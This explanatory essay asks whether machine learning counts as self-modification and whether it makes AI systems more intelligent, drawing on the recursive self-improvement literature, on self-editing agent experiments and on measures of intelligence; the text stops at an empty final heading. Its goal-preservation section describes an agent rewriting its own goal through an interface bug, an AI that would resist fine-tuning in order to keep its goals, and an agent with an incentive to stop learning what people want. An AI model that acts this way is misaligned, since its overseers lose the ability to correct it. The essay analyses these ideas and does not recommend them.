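# Does Learning Count as Self-Modification, and Does It Make an AI System More Intelligent?

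## What changes when an AI system learns

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules that engineers wrote by hand, as older programs did. It has produced chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Learning must change something in a system, because the system behaves differently afterwards, but people who forecast AI disagree about what kind of change this is. Some think a system that learns is rewriting itself, and that learning could then feed a very rapid rise in capability. Others think the system only gains information, while the part that does the learning stays the same. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know what parts a learning system has and which of them learning changes.

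### Architecture, weights and update rule

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple calculating units loosely modelled on nerve cells. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units when the model makes mistakes during training. These strengths are called *weights*. A large model has billions of them, and they store what it has learned in training.

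The *architecture* specifies how many units a model has, how they connect and what arithmetic each performs. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism lets the calculation for one word draw on the most relevant other words. The *update rule* is the procedure that takes the current weights and some data and returns new weights. If f is the architecture and U is the update rule, a model computes an output f(w, x) from its weights w and an input x, and learning from data D replaces w with U(w, D). Together, the architecture and the update rule form the *learning engine*, which determines how experience changes the model's behaviour.

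A model with a single weight is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has to learn what a taxi ride costs. Its architecture is one multiplication, fare = w × distance, and w starts at 0. The true price is 3 euros per kilometre, but the model's only data is a receipt for a 2-kilometre ride that cost 6 euros.

The update rule is gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. It uses a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Here the loss is half the square of the error, ½(2w − 6)². The slope of the loss, the rate at which it changes as w rises, is (2w − 6) × 2. Gradient descent moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, new w = old w − 0.1 × slope.

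| Step | Weight before | Predicted fare | Error | Slope | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −3.6 | −7.2 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 3.84 | −2.16 | −4.32 | 2.352 |

After three steps, the model is also better at rides that were never in its data. For 5 kilometres, it now gives 11.76 euros, up from 0 at the start. The right answer is 15.

Only the weight changed. The model still multiplies the distance by one number, and the learning rule still adjusts the weight by a tenth of the slope. Every step, even the thousandth, removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. The model also can never learn some fares. If a taxi charges 2 euros to get in and 2 euros per kilometre, then 2 kilometres cost 6 euros and 5 kilometres cost 12, and no single value of w fits both. Somebody would have to add a second weight, which means changing the architecture.

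A language model learns by the same kind of arithmetic on billions of weights at once. The toy example shows which part of the system changes, but it can mislead about how much that part can hold. Its single weight can store only a price, while billions of weights can store procedures, possibly including procedures for learning.

### From pretraining to use

The first and largest training stage of a language model is *pretraining*. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next "token" (a word or a piece of one). The loss is high when the token that actually follows was given a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that holds a broad range of information.

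*Post-training* then continues to change the weights produced by pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples chosen for a purpose, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may follow human preferences or come from an automatic check, for example of a maths answer or a piece of code. The data and the loss are new, but the architecture normally stays the same. The report finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

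Before release, developers build the model into a *system*. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system can therefore change, for instance by gaining a new database, while the weights of the model inside it stay the same.

After release, a model's weights usually stay the same. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describe the norm as a language model that is "trained once and frozen". An AI agent (a model equipped with tools to carry out tasks) may therefore solve a difficult customer request today and start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, explain that operators accept this because every weight update needs training infrastructure and new evaluations and safety checks,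 and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. They work for a company that makes an alternative, an external memory for agents, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks of updating weights. But *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on a way to keep training released models, also puts the checks ahead of the price of computing. The benchmark results, the security review and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe a model that is no longer in use.

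A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. If a user gives a chatbot three taxi receipts, 2 kilometres for 6 euros, 4 for 12 and 7 for 21, and asks for the price of 5 kilometres, it will very likely answer 15. No weight changes and no update rule runs. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model improves at a task because of material in its input. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models go on learning, defines it in the same way, as learning that works entirely through the context while the parameters (another word for the weights) stay fixed. In the notation above, x changes while w stays the same. The attention mechanism lets the calculation of the answer draw on the receipts, and pretraining has already shaped the weights so that this calculation can extract a pattern from a few cases. The chatbot therefore doesn't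 need the repeated corrections that the one-weight model needed to get close to the right price.

The gain from in-context learning is short-lived. The input has a maximum length, and Hou and colleagues note that models use some positions within it better than others. Once the receipts drop out of the input, the model performs no better than it did before. Software around the model can save notes and add them to later inputs, so the system keeps what it has learned even though the model does not.

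### Two meanings of "post-training learning"

The phrase "post-training learning" can mean learning during the post-training stage, before release, or learning after training is over, when the system is in use. Arguments about AI progress switch between these two meanings. The confusion comes partly from the stage's name, since post-training is itself training. The German technology site Heise, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, described post-training as the refinement of models "after their actual training with datasets". Specialists can also blur the distinction. Hou and colleagues, for example, classify the revision of already deployed models into successive versions as post-training.

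The claim that post-training learning will drive the next leap in AI can mean two things. It can mean that a company will run more reinforcement learning on its own computers and test the result before anybody uses it. It can also mean that copies of a system already in use will accumulate what they learn from their work, possibly with no test before the changes take effect. A person could easily believe one and reject the other.

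Below, *post-training* means the stage of training before release. *Learning after deployment* means any gain from experience once a system is in use, whether lasting or temporary, including in-context learning. *Continual learning* means learning after deployment that accumulates over time without erasing earlier abilities. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on feedback from its users and release the result as a new version. This is post-training for the new version, but it is also learning after deployment for the product as its customers know it.

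### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Forecasters use *takeoff* to mean both the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it and the speed of that change. A "hard" takeoff is abrupt and local, with one system or project pulling far ahead of the rest, while a "soft" takeoff is gradual.

The classic argument for a rapid rise in machine intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

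The conclusion needs a quantitative premise that Good's argument does not supply. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), an early theorist of AI risk, treats the question as one of returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. By his analogy, self-improvement fizzles out if k is well below one, compounds steadily if k is barely above one, much as the world economy has done, and explodes only if k is well above one. Yudkowsky expects high returns and the economist Robin Hanson expects gradual growth, and both positions are compatible with Good's remark that machines can design machines.

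This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic, defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. It contrasts this with plain self-improvement, in which one gain doesn't make the next any easier. The taxi model's improvement is the plain kind, because its prediction gets better at each step but the way it learns stays the same. If the first three steps had also raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2, every later step would have removed 80 per cent of the remaining error instead of 40, so learning would have made the model learn faster.

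The line between the two is less clear than the definition suggests. The same wiki entry counts all human progress as self-improvement without recursion, because people pass on knowledge and infrastructure but are born with the same brains as fifty thousand years ago. A critic could reply that writing, schooling and statistics sped up later discoveries, and that this is enough to count as recursion even if brains stayed the same.

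In ordinary training the loop is missing because engineers, not the model, write and run the update rule. Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights instead. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on practice maths problems and to a limited number of test runs, and they blocked gradient descent. The model wrote code that changed selected weights, compared its answers with and without the change, and submitted or withdrew the edit. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. At least some of that gain came from answers that no longer got stuck; on one problem the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached its length limit. A smaller model of the same family, given the same task, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

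The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the evidence covers one model family and maths problems, and that the newspaper found no independent replication. Five of the eight sessions with a check before submission ended in withdrawal, and one of the three submitted edits made no significant difference. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the model doing the editing never got better at editing, and the self-improvement was not recursive. In *Self-WSP* (2026), an experiment with a much smaller model, each edit that survives testing goes into the weights of the model that proposes the next edit. This makes the set-up recursive in form, but the later edits could still turn out to be no better than the early ones, or worse.

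### Three questions about learning

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would be how it learns from experience, though he added, as The Rio Times reports, that "this of course does not get us very far". In the taxi model, learning changed the number but not the instructions. Whether that counts as self-modification depends on what one takes the system to be and who has to make the change, and definitions of self-modification differ on both.

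Learning may raise a system's *general capability*, its ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across many tasks, including ones outside its training, or it may only leave the system better informed. The taxi model improved at every distance but became no better at learning anything else. That would be much harder to say of a pretrained network that can learn an unfamiliar task from three examples. Whether learning makes a system more generally capable also depends in part on how one measures intelligence.

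Whether learning alone could produce a takeoff may depend on whether a system's weights can hold better ways of learning. Good's machine designs its successors, so it can change the architecture and the update rule, while a system that only learns changes just its weights. If weights can hold better ways of learning, that restriction may not limit the system much. If they cannot, it should progress roughly as the taxi model did, with large gains at first and smaller ones as it nears the limit set by its design and data.

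## What counts as self-modification

Programmers used the term "self-modifying code" long before machine learning was common. They meant a program that rewrites its own instructions while it runs, whether or not the changes improve it. Most AI systems learn without rewriting their own instructions, so anyone who calls learning a form of self-modification needs a wider definition, and several exist.

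### Levels of self-improvement

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes three levels, the lowest of which is self-modification in the programmers' sense. Some computer viruses do this, changing their code with each copy so that antivirus software doesn't recognise them, but every copy does the same thing. The second level is self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to do its task better. Yampolskiy expects the returns to shrink quickly, because the easy gains come first and the underlying algorithm rarely becomes fundamentally better. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, which may replace the original algorithm several times.

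Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the top level in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same three levels, still finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it.

A program can modify itself repeatedly without reaching that level. Yampolskiy's example is an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it rewrites its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed in the first round, 3 per cent in the second and nothing after a few more. These rounds can make the optimiser faster, but they give it no new method of optimising.

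Most machine learning belongs on the middle level of this scheme. Yampolskiy also places "learning to learn" there, and uses Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization" for a system in which one component optimises another. The taxi model fits this description.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, counts learning as self-improvement. Turchin lists it as a separate level on which an AI can improve, alongside hardware, code and the goal system, and divides these levels into about 30 sublevels. Returns diminish on each level, but gains on different levels may multiply. If each of 30 sublevels brought a 20 per cent gain and the gains multiplied in full, the total would be about 237-fold. Turchin concludes that even self-improvement without recursion could produce a mild form of superintelligence. The gains probably wouldn't multiply in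 full, though, since a faster chip and a better algorithm often relieve the same bottleneck.

Turchin also writes that before an AI can start improving itself, it must have a model of itself, have access to its own source code, and have concluded that its goals require self-improvement. A network in pretraining meets none of these conditions. So learning is one way Turchin's self-improving AI gets better, but a system that only learns does not qualify as self-improving.

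### Learning as a fixed policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification differently, using a mathematical model. In the standard model, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept (whatever it then observes) from its environment. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a function π that takes the whole history and returns the next action. To allow for self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give every action two parts, a = (ǎ, π′), where ǎ is what the agent does in the world and π′ is the policy it will follow at the next step. The agent has modified itself only if π′ differs from its current policy.

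An agent can learn without changing its policy. Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips and can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. Its policy π has an entry for every possible history. With no history, it takes the bridge. After a clear bridge it takes the bridge again, and after a jammed bridge it takes the tunnel. The robot finds the bridge jammed on its first trip, so it takes the tunnel on its second. It has learned from experience, but π is the same function as before. π already had an entry for a jammed bridge, and the robot reached that entry when its history grew to include one.

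Another robot also begins with the bridge, but its first action installs a new policy, π′, which takes the bridge whatever happens.

| | First action | Percept | Policy on second trip | Second trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Take the bridge, keep π | Jam | π | Tunnel |
| Self-modification | Take the bridge, install π′ | Jam | π′ | Bridge |

Self-modification in this model doesn't have to be an improvement, since the robot that modified itself ends up in the traffic jam. It doesn't have to be deliberate either. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover damages its own computer by driving into a rock.

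The same reasoning applies to a neural network that runs its own update rule. In the notation of the taxi example, the network starts with weights w₀, and after an experience D its output for an input x is f(U(w₀, D), x). The architecture f, the update rule U and the starting weights w₀ are all present at the start and together make up the policy, while D is part of the history. Each experience changes the weights but not the function from history to action. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep revising which action the agent prefers in each situation, but neither counts as self-modification.

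The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an example of an agent that modifies itself. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that learns, once it has proved that the rewrite will help it reach its goals.

The model clearly defines self-modification once someone has specified the policy, but for a real system, the person describing it has to choose where the policy ends. The robot that installed π′ takes the same routes as one that has followed "always the bridge" from the beginning, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. One could also describe any self-modifying agent by a single fixed rule, "follow whichever policy you installed last".

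For a released chatbot with fixed weights, the natural choice of policy is the function f(w, x). If the company trains the chatbot further, the policy changes, but this isn't self-modification, because Everitt and colleagues include only changes that come from the agent's own actions.

The same problem arises in European law. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring tool that refits its weights every month in the documented way can therefore keep its approval. If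 the provider switched to an undocumented learning method, the tool might need a new assessment.

This is close to the idea of a fixed policy, since the assessed product includes its planned way of learning. But the legal condition is harder to meet. A policy can be mathematically fixed even if nobody can predict what it will do after a long history, whereas the Act requires the provider to determine in advance the changes to the system and to its performance. The provider of a large network can easily document the network's update rule, but can hardly predict how training on next year's data will change the network.

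### Code and data

The programmers' definition also relies on a distinction between code and data, which can depend on how a program is written. If the taxi program keeps its weight in a file and reads it whenever it calculates a fare, learning changes data. The program would produce the same fares if it instead contained the line "fare = 2.352 × distance" and rewrote that line after every receipt, but learning would then change its code.

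In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), Wang, Liu and Dougherty call it a common misunderstanding to equate recursive self-improvement with a system modifying its own source code. Languages such as Lisp and Prolog have long let programs generate and change code, but this has made no fundamental difference, because programs in other languages can get the same effects by changing data. They conclude that the distinction between code and data reflects how a system is built and has no theoretical significance.

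A system can change how it behaves without changing its code. The code that runs a language model is short, and nearly everything that distinguishes a good model from a useless one is in the weights, which a programmer would call data. When Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights, the model changed how it answered maths problems without changing any code. By contrast, a virus that reshuffles its instructions changes its code but behaves as before.

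Changes to data can differ in kind. The taxi model's learning rate of 0.1 could be stored in a settings file next to its weight. If the program overwrites the weight, it gives different fares, but if it overwrites the learning rate, it learns at a different speed from then on. Only the learning rate belongs to the *meta level*, the procedures by which a system comes to know things. The weight belongs to the *object level*, which is what the system knows and can do.

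Wang and his co-authors accept that many AI systems have these two levels, but say the boundary between them depends on the design, so object-level learning in one system may be meta-level learning in another. The boundary matters to them because they measure a system's intelligence by how fast it learns.

### Four tests

Each of these definitions combines several questions that can have different answers. The first is *what changed*, which may be the input, stored notes, surrounding software, weights or architecture. The second is *who caused it*. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement "direct" if the system makes all the changes itself and "indirect" if humans and AI make them together. The third is *whether the update rule changed*, or more broadly, whether the system's way of improving changed. This separates recursive from plain self-improvement. The fourth is *whether the system chose the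 change for its effect* on its own later behaviour. Turchin's conditions for self-improvement require such a choice, and the rover that hits a rock has not made one.

| Case | What changed | Who caused it | Update rule changed? | Chosen for its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Weights | Engineers and their training program | No | No |
| Self-play | Weights | Training program, using the system's own games | No | No |
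| Agent writing notes | Stored text | The agent | Usually not | Yes, if it writes them to guide later work |
| Model choosing its own training data | Weights | The model picks, the training program updates | No | Yes, if it picks data for what they will teach |
| Agent editing its own tools | Software around the model | The agent | Only if it uses those tools to improve itself | Yes |
| Model training its successor | Another model's weights | The model | Possibly, in the successor | Yes, but the effect is on another system |
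| Person studying | Connections in the brain | The person | Sometimes | Yes |
| Person having brain surgery | Brain tissue | The surgeon, at the patient's request | Possibly | Yes |

In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. This looks more like self-modification than pretraining does, because the program produces its own training data. But the program chooses its moves to win games, not for how they will change its weights. A model that picks its own training material can choose it for how it will change the weights. Experiments such as *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in which a model writes the text for its own fine-tuning, come close to this.

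Pretraining counts as self-modification only if the training program is considered part of the system. Few people would include the program, because engineers run it on their own schedule and disconnect it before release. Including it would also leave the last column unchanged, since gradient descent does not compare alternative futures for the network.

Most people would call brain surgery a modification of oneself but would not say the same of studying, even though the student makes the change herself and the surgical patient does not. The difference is that a surgeon changes the brain directly, while a book changes it through the eyes. Surgery doesn't necessarily have a deeper effect, since someone who studies statistics or memory techniques may learn better for the rest of her life. The everyday sense of "modification" is a poor guide for AI systems because training combines direct and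 indirect change. The content comes from experience, as in studying, but a program writes it directly into the weights, as in surgery.

Below, *self-modification* means a change that a system makes to what determines its own behaviour. Changes to weights count as much as changes to code, since the two differ only in implementation. Ordinary pretraining is not self-modification, because the system does not bring about the change, but a model that chooses its own training data at least partly modifies itself. A system can meet this definition without changing its update rule, and arguments about takeoff mostly depend on whether that rule changes.

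### Agents that edit their own code

The Gödel machine remains theoretical because proving that a change to a complex program will help is practically impossible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The researchers began with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, their program picks a "parent" from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent tries ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

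After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, but the agents built themselves an editing tool that replaces single passages instead of whole files, and a workflow that makes several attempts and has another model pick the best.

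Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the agents also got better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing. This version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. That is the study's best evidence that self-editing made the agents better at later self-editing. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the run, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the difference was smaller, 23.0 against 33.0 per cent.

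The design relies on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. That is reasonable in coding, where both are the same kind of work, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Hyperagents*, which has the same first author as the earlier system. They also point out that the agents in that system could not change the hand-written procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve. A "hyperagent" combines the agent that does the task and the "meta agent" that makes the changes in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including itself.

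| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The same, plus the procedure for deciding on and making changes |
| Frozen | Weights, instruction procedure, choice of parents, tests | Weights, choice of parents (in the main experiments), tests, range of tasks |

The extra freedom brought no advantage in coding. The hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the older system's. The extra freedom did help in two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores of five runs.

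| | Starting agent | Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Version adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The starting score of zero in the paper-review row makes the gain look larger than it was, because the starting agent did not put its answers in the required format. Part of the later improvement came from learning that format. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand is not statistically significant, but they matched that version without the manual work.

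A further experiment comes closer to isolating the ability to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from these two jobs to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, and kept the meta agent fixed. Within 50 rounds, the transferred hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, and transferring neither gave 0.0. The useful part of the transfer was therefore a better way of making improvements, which is a change at the meta level.

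Much of this better method was record-keeping. The hyperagents had written themselves a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. In one note, they wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh and that the next version should combine its critical reasoning with another reviewer's better balance. An agent that writes notes can therefore change how it improves, although it usually does not (see the table of cases).

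The advantage faded, however, in a longer run where the meta agent was free to change again. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not significant. If each improvement had made the next one larger, the gap should have widened. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

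Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the track records of whole lineages of agents. Using lineages makes sense if an agent that programs well can produce modified versions that program poorly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents modified themselves without changing any weights, so they did not learn in the sense that a neural network learns. A network in pretraining does learn in this sense, but it does not modify itself.

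### Whether a successor is the same self

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine changes a copy of itself and stays in the archive unchanged, so strictly speaking it doesn't modify itself. People still call this self-modification, presumably because the copy shares most of its code with the parent. A model that trains a successor from scratch is even further from modifying itself, since the two may share no code, weights or memories.

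Yampolskiy pointed out that if a system replaces most of its source code from one generation to the next, it is unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", which leaves out "self". Such a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

The identity of the system matters little for the growth of capability. Good's argument works just as well if every machine builds a better one and is then switched off, as long as each generation passes on a greater ability to build the next. It can pass on this ability through a design, a training method or a set of research notes.

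Recent usage has moved toward a wider definition of recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) still requires a single system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and then runs in its revised form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) drops the single-system requirement. It allows the process to involve AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The narrower definition excludes a laboratory whose AI writes most of the code for the next model, unless the laboratory itself counts as the system. The wider definition may include it, but the share of work that AI does is not enough to establish this. There would also have to be evidence that each cycle makes the next one more productive.

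In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems improving themselves, from chatbots that correct their own drafts to systems that carry out AI research. Of these papers, 139 cover systems that carry out AI research, where Chen and colleagues write that improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". Yampolskiy considered mixed teams of humans and AI in 2015, but he wrote that one could not really speak of self-improvement while the human scientists stayed unenhanced. Improvement by such teams has since become a central meaning of the term.

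Chen and colleagues draw the line differently, based on the standard by which a system judges its improvements. In "bounded self-refinement", the system improves against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard to constrain it. Nearly all the papers they collected are about the bounded kind. The hyperagents can rewrite much of their machinery but not the tests that score them, so a fixed outside standard still constrains them.

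The wider usage makes misunderstandings more likely. A company can report that its AI contributes to recursive self-improvement because the AI speeds up the research that leads to the next model. A reader thinking of Schmidhuber's machine will picture a program rewriting itself without supervision, even though people at the company may still choose the research questions, approve the training run and decide whether to release the model.

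### Preserving goals

The successor's identity matters more when we ask whether a system's goals survive the change. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its goal with one that gives the full score of 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

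The value of a plan in this model is the sum of the utilities of all future steps, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility of u per step adds up to u/(1 − γ), or 10u. For example, good play might give a utility of 0.2 per step and careless play 0.05. The totals in the table start from the first move after the edit.

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Foresees its own careless play? | Value if it edits its goal | Value if it does not |
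|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 10 | 2 |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | 2 | 2 |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent edits its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to editing its goal because it expects to behave as before whether or not it does, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy for its original goal will only switch to policies that serve that goal equally well.

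The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if highly capable AI is dangerous to people because nobody knows how to give it the right goals, an AI that builds a more capable AI runs the same risk. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paper clips and came to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a more capable version with the same reward, and that version discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The new version is an improvement by the reward's standard but a failure by the original AI's, because it will use the metal in a way the original does not value.

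This argument applies whether the AI builds a separate successor or retrains itself on new data. Salib says the point is about preserving goals, not identity, so it doesn't matter whether the later system is still the same one. Even exact copies may not be safe. If the original's goal is that *it* should bend as much metal as possible, each copy has the same goal about itself and becomes a rival. Faster hardware would be comparatively safe because it leaves the goals unchanged, though Salib thinks a great increase in speed could eventually change them too.

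Salib predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level AI, at least if the AI systems get to decide. He expects an AI to gain three abilities in order: recognising the danger of improving itself, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. The prediction depends on this order, because an AI that could improve itself before it understood the risk would do so, at least for a while. The argument also requires a system that has stable goals and decides for itself whether to change. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited their code because the surrounding program instructed them to, and developers can go on training new models whatever the old ones would prefer.

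Salib disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about how much ordinary learning threatens a system's goals. In Everitt and colleagues' mathematical model, the utility function is separate from everything the agent learns, so learning doesn't change the agent's goals. A neural network has no such separation. Salib describes its goals as scattered across billions of parameters that nobody can read, and every round of training changes those same parameters. A network that tried to preserve its goals would therefore have as much reason to resist fine-tuning as to resist a rewrite of its code.

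Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for one special case, an agent whose goal changes as it learns what people want. If the agent judges the future by its current goal, it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

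## Knowledge, skill and general capability

An agent that stops learning can still do everything it could do before. Whether it has become less intelligent depends on whether intelligence means what a system can do or how well it learns to do new things. Whether learning makes a system more intelligent also depends largely on which definition is used, and researchers who have proposed formal measures use different ones.

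### Ability and its rate of growth

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty write S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and assume for the sake of argument that some test could measure it. They propose that a system's intelligence is S′(t), the rate at which S rises, rather than S(t) itself. They also distinguish four types of system.

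| Type | Ability S | Rate S′ | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (blue) | Constant | Zero | Traditional software |
| P (pink) | Rises towards a ceiling | Falls towards zero | Most machine learning |
| G (green) | Rises without a ceiling | Constant and positive | Many projects that aim at general AI |
| R (red) | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially | None; they doubt anyone can build one |

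Wang develops a general AI system called NARS, which belongs in the G row, so his own project ranks above most machine learning on this measure.

The argument for S′ comes from human intelligence tests. An IQ was originally a child's "mental age" divided by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this ratio as a measure of learning speed. People start life with similar abilities, so a child who is ahead at eight must have learned faster. Computers start with different abilities, though. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic but has never learned anything. Wang therefore calls a high S "skill" and wants intelligence tests to be dynamic, tracking how a score rises over time.

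Suppose system P has S = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) and system G has S = 2t.

| Time | S of P | S of G | S′ of P | S′ of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 63 | 20 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 30 | 95 | 60 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60 | 99.8 | 120 | 0.02 | 2 |

At t = 30, P has more ability than G (95 compared with 60) but a lower rate of learning (0.5 compared with 2). If S′ is intelligence, then P, which has done nothing but learn, started out five times as intelligent as G and is now a quarter as intelligent.

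This is hard to accept, because P still learns in exactly the same way. It always closes the gap to 100 at a rate of a tenth of the gap per unit of time, much as the taxi model removes 40 per cent of its remaining error at each step. Its S′ falls because it has less left to learn. We wouldn't call a student less intelligent because she has nearly finished a textbook and gains less from another hour with it than a beginner does.

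Wang could reply that an intelligent system would move on to something else, and that P has reached a ceiling because it cannot. That is a good reply if the ceiling is in the system, as it is when the taxi model is given a fare with a starting charge. But a test with only 100 problems brings every learner's S′ down to zero, including the best learner's. Giving P a new subject could show whether the ceiling is in P or in the test. If its S′ goes back up to 10, P learns as well as it ever did.

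The analogy with IQ doesn't quite support S′ either. Mental age divided by actual age is an average rate since birth, not the current rate. At t = 30, P's average is 95/30, or about 3.2, and G's is 2, so P is ahead again.

Wang and his co-authors also describe intelligence as a system's meta-level procedures, which they take to be mostly built in. Wang writes that better performance by NARS due to training and education should not count as a gain in intelligence. On this view, ordinary learning leaves intelligence roughly unchanged. Wang claims only that intelligence changes much less than skill during a system's lifetime, not that it never changes. How much less has to be learned from real systems, because it doesn't follow from a definition.

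### A score that already includes learning

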